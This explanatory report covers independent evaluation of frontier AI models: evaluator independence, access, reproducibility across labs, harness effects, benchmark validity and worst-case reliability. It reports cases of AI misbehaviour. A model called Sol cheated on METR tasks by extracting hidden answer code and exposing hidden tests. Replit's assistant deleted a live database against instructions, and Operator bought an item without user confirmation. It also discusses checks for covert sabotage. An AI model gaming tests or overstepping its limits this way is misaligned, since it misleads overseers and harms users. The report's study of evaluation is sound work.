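Some evaluators deal with the payment problem by refusing the money. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its review of the July attack on Hugging Face. But it could do the review only because OpenAI gave it access to internal records. It will need that access again for future reviews, so even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to avoid offending the developer.

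OpenAI also tried out a closer arrangement that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, each sent one researcher into the company. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026) describes the terms. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but worked under escort and on OpenAI's devices. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

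In September, Anthropic and then OpenAI pledged to "embed" independent evaluators, who would work inside the company with privileges similar to an employee's and test models before release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made his pledge on 12 September. On 18 September, Anthropic announced an arrangement with the consultancy Accenture, which Kalkar and colleagues describe as spinning out a full-service evaluation practice. They consider Anthropic's promise of "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks" too vague. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether the company's approach will lead to meaningful oversight.

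The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the same day as the Accenture announcement. Besides the conditions on ownership and pay, the Forum asks that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies that admit them. A large consultancy that helps clients adopt AI might find this difficult, depending on its other work with the developer. The Forum also wants each company to embed several organisations with different expertise, and to let them report disagreements with one another or with its staff. Under its proposals, companies would have only a limited time to redact findings before publication, and could do so only to protect specified interests such as privacy and security. Evaluators would have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, and their funding would not be withdrawn because of an unfavourable finding.

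The letter cites AEF-1, a longer standard from the same Forum, as one way to write down such conditions. Under AEF-1, evaluators are to keep staff off an assessment if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in the company. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in the standard. By his reading, the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the evaluators' donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He gives the example of an evaluator who, during an evaluation, receives a lucrative job offer from the company he is evaluating.

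The Forum could close most of these gaps with stricter disclosure rules and a waiting period between jobs. Bak-Coleman's other main objection is harder to address, because an evaluator who hopes to be invited to test the next model has a reason to go easy on this one. Disclosure will not remove that incentive as long as the developer chooses whom to invite.

### OpenAI's agreements and dismissals

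On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses what goes on inside models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out some of the terms. Apollo would have six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether training had given models an incentive to work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR could set its own priorities, but only within one training run and the agreed access.

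The publication terms are better than in the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or there is independent proof. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal.

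Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and the evaluators are credible, but he thinks the access they grant falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He also suspects that Goodfire's part is closer to contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The agreements do not solve the selection problem, since OpenAI chose all four organisations.

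The rule about employees matters because an embedded evaluator relies on insiders to explain what the records mean, and the developer employs those insiders. This became a public issue in early October, after OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which he wrote that talking to METR was his job. He also wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, but had given him no details and nothing in writing.

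Balesni similarly wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the three researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before passing it on. They feared that the dismissals had made former colleagues less willing to speak freely.

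OpenAI rejected this account. Its statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), cites an internal investigation that found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the breach went beyond what the researchers described in their letter and that the firings were unrelated to raising safety concerns. It declined to give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

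Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, but it could also use that reason as a pretext. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports Balesni's worry that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. That hasn't happened so far, as METR was one of the four organisations that signed in November. An employee who read both accounts would still not know what they can safely tell an evaluator. A written rule on what staff may share, agreed before the evaluator arrives, would protect both the employee and the company's secrets.

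### What access allows an evaluator to find out

A developer can grant or withhold different kinds of access separately. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into model access, information about the model, and time.

With black-box access, the evaluator can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine all the internals and train the model further. The developer may share very little information, or it may share details of the training data, the safeguards and its own test results. Evaluators may have less than a week, as Apollo and the AI Security Institute did with Anthropic's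 Claude Sonnet 4.5, or more than 20 working days.

Charnock and colleagues combine these into three levels:

| Level | Model access | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A model with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

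Limited access tends to make a model look safer than it is. Suppose an evaluator has four days to test a version of the model that refuses most dangerous requests. The evaluator may honestly report that it found no serious hacking ability, when another two weeks and a version without the refusals would have revealed one. The developer then gets a reassuring result even though the evaluator was not lenient. More access can also correct the opposite error, since an evaluator with time to rerun its tests is less likely to overstate a danger.

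However, developers have reasons for caution. A model that doesn't refuse requests could help a malicious evaluator carry out a cyberattack. Next-word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. An evaluator that works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, and rooms where visitors can read documents but not copy them. For the deepest access, they also suggest encrypted computing methods, but concede that these are not yet efficient enough for reliable use at scale.

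When the evaluator is admitted also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before selling it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model is running, which no test of the model alone will show. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to gain from this argument, but the Hugging Face attack does support the argument.

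Giving an evaluator access does not in itself establish anything. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the newly promised access produces useful results. Suppose a developer hands over records of a million actions by its agents, and the evaluator searches them and finds no sabotage. This is good evidence only if the search would have found sabotage had there been any. The evaluator could check by adding a hundred faked cases to the records and counting how many the search finds. If it finds 95, the clean result is meaningful evidence, at least about sabotage that resembles the fakes. If it finds only 20, the evaluator has learned very little despite having excellent access.

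### The developers' case

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, holds that outside assessments complement a company's internal safety work rather than replace it. Internal teams know their systems and how they built them, and are present throughout development. According to the Forum, outsiders can confirm the company's work by rerunning tests or checking its reasoning, test the same safety claims with their own methods, or supply expertise and staff that the company lacks.

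The Forum is right that an outsider would take a long time to learn what the internal team already knows. It also acknowledges that outsiders who rerun a company's tests often find subtle errors, such as a scoring method with a hidden bias or a result that depends on small changes in wording. The Forum suggests concentrating on surprising results and those close to a limit, for example when a developer reports that its model falls narrowly below a threshold for dangerous capability. This seems a sensible place to start, given how many reports in Gujarat were just under the limit.

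The three functions need different degrees of independence. If a biologist helps a developer design a better test, it hardly matters that the developer chose and paid her. It matters a great deal if the developer then cites her involvement as outside confirmation that its model is safe. The Forum's report describes its members' practices and leaves the developer to decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply they should look. That is reasonable when outsiders provide extra expertise, but when they are meant to provide confirmation, it gives the developer control over its own evaluation.

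### Taking the choice away from the developer

Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common fund that would select and pay the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, that is roughly $10 million to $50 million each, which they compare to the audit fees of large listed companies. An independent nonprofit would run the fund. Assessors would have to stop assessing a company after a set period, and they would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

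Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum recruit the first members and provide the first money. The weakness is that developers would join voluntarily, so a company that disliked its assessor could presumably stop contributing. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts, is also a voluntary arrangement, but its funding is partly protected. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, so it can't take the money back after an unwelcome ruling, though Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still depends on Meta to top up the trust.

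Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies be required by law to pay a fund administrator in advance, on a sliding scale. Neither the companies nor the evaluators would have any part in the administrator's governance. Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a plan of what they would test and what access they need. The administrator would reject technically inadequate bids before comparing prices, so that the cheapest evaluator doesn't win by doing less. A company could object to the chosen evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it could not pick another. The administrator would pay the evaluator as each stage was completed and would not need to see the findings.

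They also address access, which a fund alone cannot guarantee. If a company refused to hand over information, it would have to propose an alternative, and an arbitration authority would make a binding decision. If the information still didn't arrive, the evaluator could report that it had insufficient evidence, so a company could no longer pass by withholding records that might have made it fail.

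This plan is closer than the other to what worked in Gujarat. It takes the choice of evaluator away from the company and pays evaluators from a central pool. It also reserves money for repeat evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. But it relies on a law and several institutions that do not exist yet, and it would give the administrator a great deal of power over a small field. Evaluators would no longer need to please developers, but they might write the plans they thought the administrator wanted. To offer some protection against this, Kalkar and colleagues propose published rules, rotation among qualified evaluators and a selection committee whose members serve fixed terms.

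*Frontier AI Auditing* leaves the payment question more open. It calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company, for standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for waiting periods when people move between developers and auditors in either direction. Its main contribution is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much of an audit's conclusion rests on the company's word. (They are easy to confuse with the access levels above, which describe only what the evaluator was given.)

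At the first level of auditing in *Frontier AI Auditing*, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. The second level requires them to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the whole organisation. By the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for all advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and describes the third and fourth as not yet feasible.

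With an assurance level, readers would know how much they have to worry about, though the evaluator would be no more independent. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* placed the best existing practice at the first level. An evaluator working at that level can do everything right and still be deliberately misled by the company it evaluates.

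## Whether different evaluators get the same result

Suppose an independent fund sends the same model to two evaluators that have no reason to please the developer. One reports that the model solves 40 per cent of a set of hacking challenges, and the other reports 60 per cent. A regulator can't act on either figure until somebody explains the gap. Accredited testing assumes that two competent laboratories testing the same item will usually agree within the uncertainty they state.

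### How laboratories compare results

Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory measures the same item several times over a short period, with the same method, staff and equipment. Reproducibility is how closely results agree across laboratories that each use their own staff and equipment. Good repeatability doesn't guarantee good reproducibility. For example, a kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams too high gives the same reading every time, but that reading differs from those of accurate scales.

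To find an error like this, a laboratory needs something whose value it can trust. A reference material is a substance uniform and stable enough in some property to serve this purpose. A certified reference material also comes with a value for that property and an uncertainty. A laboratory that tests drinking water might use a bottle of water certified to contain 8.0 micrograms of lead per litre, give or take 0.3.

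In an interlaboratory comparison, such as a proficiency test, several laboratories measure the same material. The z-score judges a laboratory by the organiser's tolerance. Another common score judges it by its own claims:

E = (x_lab − x_ref) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²)

Here x_lab is the laboratory's result, x_ref is the reference value, and each U is the margin of error around one of these values, which should contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time. A score between −1 and 1 is satisfactory.

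Suppose two laboratories both report 8.6 for the bottle of water. Laboratory A states an uncertainty of 0.8, so its score is 0.6 / √(0.8² + 0.3²), or 0.70, and it passes. Laboratory B states an uncertainty of 0.3, scores 1.41 and fails, because it claimed a precision it does not have. A laboratory could also pass by stating a uselessly large uncertainty, so a customer has to look at the stated uncertainty, U, as well as the score, E.

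### A simple test that evaluators can reproduce

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested one leading model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. It then compared its results with the scores the developers had published. For GPT-5, OpenAI had reported 85.7 per cent and Epoch measured 84.5. For Grok 4, xAI had reported 87.5 and Epoch measured 87.0. The widest gap was 2.8 percentage points, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and none of the eight gaps was statistically significant.

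These results are reassuring, but the check could not have detected moderate inflation in developers' scores. Epoch's standard errors ranged from 2 to 3.2 points, so a developer's figure had to differ from Epoch's by about 4 to 6 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Six of the eight published figures were higher than Epoch's, although the average excess was below 1 point.

GPQA Diamond is easy to reproduce because evaluators need only a prompt template, the question and four possible answers. Even so, Epoch AI found that four public code libraries for running the test use four different templates, and that their default temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses words, range from 0 to 1. Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures with one open model and got average scores from 74 to 80 per cent, a spread that chance could explain on a test this small.

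### Three governments test one model

In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public question sets, as a pilot for joint testing by an international network of such institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes what happened. (The network has since changed its name and, according to UK AISI (2026), has ten members.)

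One set, GSM8K, contains school mathematics problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Their results still differed by more than 5 percentage points. After sharing code and reading the transcripts together, they traced the gap to their limits on answer length and to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text. Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, compared with 96.4 for the United States and 94.8 for Britain.

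Laboratories in an ordinary interlaboratory comparison submit their results before seeing anyone else's, so agreement reached after joint debugging is weaker evidence of competence. A client who had hired only the Singaporean team would have received a result of 89.9 and had no reason to doubt it.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the three teams prompted the model differently, and faulty code played no part in the gap. The American team, which had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its prompts, scored 82.7. The other two used basic instructions without step-by-step reasoning. Singapore included four worked examples and scored 77.5, and Britain included none and scored 73.3.

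No reference value exists for Llama's reading ability, but the E formula can be used to compare the British and American results with each other. The British result had an uncertainty of ±0.4 and the American one ±0.3. The network did not define these uncertainties, but they are about one standard error for tests of this size, so U is roughly double, or 0.8 and 0.6. This gives E = (73.3 − 82.7) / √(0.8² + 0.6²), or −9.4. The corrected GSM8K scores also fall outside the satisfactory range, but only slightly, at −1.02.

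The score of −9.4 could have arisen without either team making a mistake, because their stated uncertainties covered chance variation but left out the choice of prompt. If each team had added a standard deviation of 5 points for that choice, U would have been about 10 for both and E would have been −0.66, a comfortable pass. But a result of 73 per cent, give or take 10 points, is too vague for many decisions. Evaluators can either standardise the prompts or accept the wider range.

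#### The later exercises

*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) describes the network's second exercise, which explored whether results depend on the language of the test. The institutes standardised the method more in the third exercise, which tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that British, Australian and European Union teams ran two open models on two sets of capture-the-flag challenges with the same temperature, tools, number of attempts and limit on text. Each team then varied different settings.

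Most of the variations made little difference. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect on success, and doubling the text limit produced almost no extra successes. A higher temperature reduced one model's performance but not the other's. This suggests that laboratories sharing a method could still compare results despite small departures from it. But the teams tested only two models and a few variations. They also found faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks that the models failed.

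Marking caused more disagreement. In another part of the exercise, Singapore tested agents in nine languages on tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. People from the participating institutes and two language models marked the transcripts as safe or unsafe. One model disagreed with the human markers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The models were usually more lenient than the humans, though in Mandarin Chinese they were stricter.

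The human markers also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) have since evaluated how agents handle sensitive data in everyday use, and they also list differing opinions about a task as a possible source of inconsistent marks. More careful marking won't remove this kind of disagreement, so the laboratories have to agree in advance on what counts as safe.

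None of the three exercises scored the institutes against one another. Seah and colleagues say the aim was to understand problems of method. That is sensible in a new field, but the exercises do not show how closely the institutes would agree if they worked separately.

### The harness is part of what evaluators measure

Evaluators have many more choices to make when a model acts as an agent. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, changed scores by up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and up to 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. How an evaluator connects to the model can matter even more. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on another agent test between its own connection software and the commonly used alternative.

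Some of the variation comes from companies that host open models for others to use. Epoch sent GPQA Diamond questions to the same models through different hosts, and the results differed for every model. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers, and some allowed shorter answers than they advertised. One host never received the setting for how long the model should reason, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Epoch found these problems more often with newer models, which evaluators most want to test quickly.

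The largest harness effect on a prominent test appeared in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games that an AI agent has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, published on the same day, of 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, calls the first its Standard harness. It lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The second, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that they still fit. The two headline scores came from different settings for reasoning effort, but this explains very little of the gap. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7 with the Standard harness and 98.6 with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still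 scored 96.7 with the Provider Adapter.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with features its own developer designed for it. OpenAI had argued for the second approach in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). When its staff switched on the same two features for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. They recommend these settings because they match how customers use the model. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but its argument is reasonable if the aim is to predict what the model will do in the company's own products.

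An agent's score depends on the harness used to test it, much as the measured fat content of a food depends on the solvent used to extract the fat. Laboratories agree on a solvent and name it in their reports. "Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3" is likewise incomplete without the harness, and leaving it out can mislead people. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, and that was the proper figure to compare with Sol's.

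### How to score a model that cheats

Two evaluators could use the same model, tasks and harness and still report very different results if they score cheating differently. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests' contents. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same type of harness.

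| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three estimates come from the same attempts, but the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. The range of 5 to 40 hours excludes both of the other estimates because it reflects only the uncertainty that remains after someone has chosen a scoring rule.

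Each rule has a drawback. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

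Laboratories could agree on a rule beforehand, but they would also have to be equally good at detecting cheating. If evaluator A notices nine out of ten cheating attempts and evaluator B notices five, they will report different results under the same rule. METR adds that the prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats.

### What an accuracy figure refers to

Evaluators can agree on the harness and the scoring and still mean different things by "accuracy". *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider class of similar questions.

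Suppose a test has n questions and the evaluator runs each one k times. In simplified form, the squared standard error of the average score is:

- for benchmark accuracy, W / (nk)
- for generalised accuracy, W / (nk) + V / n

W is the variance between repeated runs of the same question, averaged over the questions. V is the variance between questions, which is large if the model scores high on some and low on others.

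If a model answers the same 140 of 200 questions correctly every time, W is zero and its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70 per cent. V is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, so the standard error of its generalised accuracy is √(0.21 / 200), about 3.2 percentage points, and the 95 per cent range is roughly 64 to 76 per cent. More runs won't narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes entirely from the choice of questions, so the evaluator would have to write more questions.

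Many evaluators calculate one standard error from the spread of scores across questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, explains that this works for generalised accuracy but makes the range for benchmark accuracy too wide. This matters when two laboratories run the same questions, because their scores reflect the same choice of questions and should agree more closely than the usual range implies. The wider range would be correct if each laboratory had drawn its own questions from a common pool. Epoch's standard errors on GPQA Diamond were about what the choice of 198 questions would produce, so its comparison with developers' scores probably allowed too much disagreement.

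AI 800-3 also demonstrates a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. In data from 22 leading models on three tests, this gave narrower ranges for generalised accuracy but required more assumptions. The method can also help find bad questions. GPQA Diamond's own difficulty labels bore little relation to how hard the questions were for the models, and NIST suggests that some of the labels may be wrong.

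Generalised accuracy extends a result only to questions similar to those in the test. If the same kind of mistake recurs in a test, the wider class of questions contains it too.

### Agreement on a faulty test

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Comparing results from different laboratories can't establish this. For example, if ten laboratories gave driving licence applicants the same spelling test and marked it correctly, their results would agree closely but would not measure driving ability.

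One real example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. In each task, a model receives a description of a bug in open-source software and must write a fix, which hidden tests then check. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after three software engineers had independently reviewed each problem, and AI developers widely adopted it to measure programming ability.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138, or about 16 per cent of the full set. In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One task's tests required a function named "get_annotation", which was not in the task description, so a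 working repair that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

These flaws made models look worse than they were, but OpenAI also found a problem that made them look better. All the leading models it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions from memory, so they had seen at least some of the material in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In the case OpenAI describes, the model's written reasoning included details from the software's release notes.

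Two accredited laboratories running SWE-bench Verified would have used the same hidden tests on the same contaminated models. Their E scores could have been close to zero while both laboratories gave a wrong impression of how well the models program.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this set too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated process with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, while a separate review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

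If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80 per cent, at least 10 per cent of all the tasks are broken ones that the model passed. Some of these passes may be genuine, but the engineers judged the tests for 9.4 per cent of the tasks to be so limited that an incomplete repair could pass. OpenAI sells programming tools and has an interest in which tests people trust. But it published examples that outsiders can check, and the second audit contradicted OpenAI's own advice.

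The problem extends well beyond programming. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 popular tests and identified 57 ways a test could mislead someone who relies on it for a decision. All 26 carried a significant risk of at least one kind. Five reviewers independently checked one test for 196 possible safeguards and were unanimous on 117. Their agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

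### What a reference would need to be

AI evaluators have no certified reference sample equivalent to the bottle of water. An openly released model could serve as one if each laboratory ran it at the same numerical precision, on its own machines or those of a host it had checked. Several laboratories would have to establish the model's reference value in a study, testing it many times with an agreed harness, and the value would hold only for that harness and task set. Agreement on a harness is still some way off. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments that closed in March 2026, described consistent practices for reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". NIST (2026) also reports that a meeting of the international network in December 2025 reached a "preliminary consensus" on automated tests.

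The reference model would also have to behave like the models that laboratories test for real decisions. Medical laboratories have a similar problem with processed blood samples, which can give misleading readings on an analyser that measures fresh blood correctly. Testing an old model that never exploits bugs could show that an evaluator's harness works, but not whether the evaluator would catch cheating by a model like GPT-5.6 Sol. A useful collection of reference models would include one that cheats at a known rate, along with models of different strengths, since Epoch AI found that harnesses matter most for weaker models. The organisers would have to add newer models regularly and test them alongside the old ones to keep results comparable across years.

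A reference task set would need proof that every task can be solved in the environment supplied. Its developers should also check that the scoring accepts several correct solutions and rejects several incomplete ones. This would be expensive, since three expert reviews per task were not enough for SWE-bench Verified.

The tasks would also have to stay secret, which becomes harder with each use because a developer receives the questions whenever an evaluator tests a model on the developer's servers. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding faults of the kind OpenAI found in public tasks. The organisers could retire a batch of tasks every year or so and publish it for anyone to audit. Any faults would be found too late to correct decisions already made with that batch, but the task writers could avoid them in the next one.

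Laboratories could check their marking separately with a fixed collection of recorded attempts that experts have already marked. This would be much cheaper because nobody would have to run a model. The collection should contain honest successes, obvious cheating and borderline cases. Where the experts couldn't agree, it should record how they split. If it left out the disputed cases, laboratories would appear to agree more closely than they do in practice.

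## Reporting worst-case performance on intended tasks

Two laboratories that use the same harness and grade every attempt the same way must still decide which number to report. This decision most resembles ordinary engineering when the concern is that an AI system will fail at its intended task, as a rope might fail to hold. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of such failures. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without asking the user to confirm. An average success rate would count each of these as one failed task, just as it would count a misnamed folder.

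NIST's draft guide to automated testing mentions that high-stakes risk assessments may focus on best-case or worst-case behaviour. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to recommend that evaluators report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as the average. But "worst case" has no definite meaning unless the evaluator states what varied during the test.

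### Choosing what to vary

An evaluator who wants the worst result from an airline's customer-service agent could look for it in at least five places:

- Repeated runs of one request. The agent might approve a refund three times out of five and refuse it twice.
- Rewordings. The agent might book the right flight for "Friday morning" and the wrong one for "Friday AM".
- Environments. The flight database might return its fields in a new order, or fail to respond.
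- Users. The agent might serve most customers well but fail those who write in Spanish.
- Attackers. Somebody might try one story after another until the agent pays an undeserved refund.

Average and worst-case scores can differ greatly. An evaluator might give an agent 100 requests, each in five wordings. If the agent handles half of the requests correctly in all five wordings and the other half in four of the five, its average score is 90 per cent. Its worst-case score, which counts a request as handled only if the agent gets every wording right, is 50 per cent.

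An evaluator can sample runs, rewordings, environments and users that resemble real use and estimate how often the agent fails. This doesn't work for attackers, because an attacker searches for the rare wording that succeeds and then keeps using it. Rabanser and colleagues leave attackers out of their study to keep its scope clear, and the statistics below apply only to failures that nobody is trying to cause.

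The evaluator also has to define failure. Pan, Hong and Xie argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. They would count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, but would count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning is unsupported and passes the case to a person. An evaluator who marked every such handover as a failure would make cautious systems look worse than reckless ones.

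### Five ways to summarise bad performance

Two agents could each succeed on 90 per cent of attempts at a set of 100 tasks but fail in different ways. Agent A always fails the same ten tasks and completes the other 90. Agent B has a one-in-ten chance of failing any task on any attempt. As Princeton University points out, the owner of an agent like A can identify the tasks it fails and do something about them, but the owner of an agent like B can't tell which attempt will fail next.

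| Summary | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Success rate on the worst task (minimum) | 0% | 90% |
| Success rate that 95% of tasks reach (low quantile) | 0% | 90% |
| Success rate in the worst group, if A's ten bad tasks are all the refund requests | 0% | 90% |
| Chance of succeeding on all of eight attempts (pass^8) | 90% | 43% |

The last row uses a measure called pass^k, which is the chance that an agent completes a task on every one of k attempts, averaged over tasks. Agent A gets 90 per cent for any k, because repetition changes nothing. Agent B gets 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent. If a company has agent B do the same job every day for eight days, it will probably see at least one failure. (A measure with a confusingly similar name, pass@k, counts a task as solved if any of the k attempts succeeds. Agent B's pass@8 is almost exactly 100 per cent.)

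An evaluator would rank A below B by worst task but above B by worst run, and both rankings are valid. An airline that can send all refund requests to human staff would probably prefer A. If an airline can't do that, choosing A would leave every customer who wants a refund without help.

The table gives true success rates, but an evaluator can only estimate them, and the lowest estimate is especially sensitive to chance. If the evaluator ran agent B eight times on each of the 100 tasks, there is a 98 per cent probability that at least one task would show five successes or fewer. The report would then give a worst-task score of 63 per cent or lower, even though agent B is equally good at every task. Adding tasks would usually lower the minimum further.

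A low quantile is steadier because an unlucky result on one task can't move it much, but it leaves out everything below the cut-off. If agent A always failed four tasks instead of ten, 95 per cent of tasks would still have a success rate of 100 per cent, and the summary would not show that the agent was useless for those four.

The worst-group score suits systems that serve distinct populations, such as a system that sorts medical records at several hospitals. It also requires a large sample from each group. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time at all ten hospitals and the evaluator checks only 20 records from each, the lowest of the ten scores will average about 79 per cent. A reader could easily attribute that low score to the hospital's record format when it is due to chance.

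Severity-weighted measures try to separate the deleted database from the misnamed folder. Rabanser and colleagues give each task in which the agent broke a rule a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on the worst violation, and calculate

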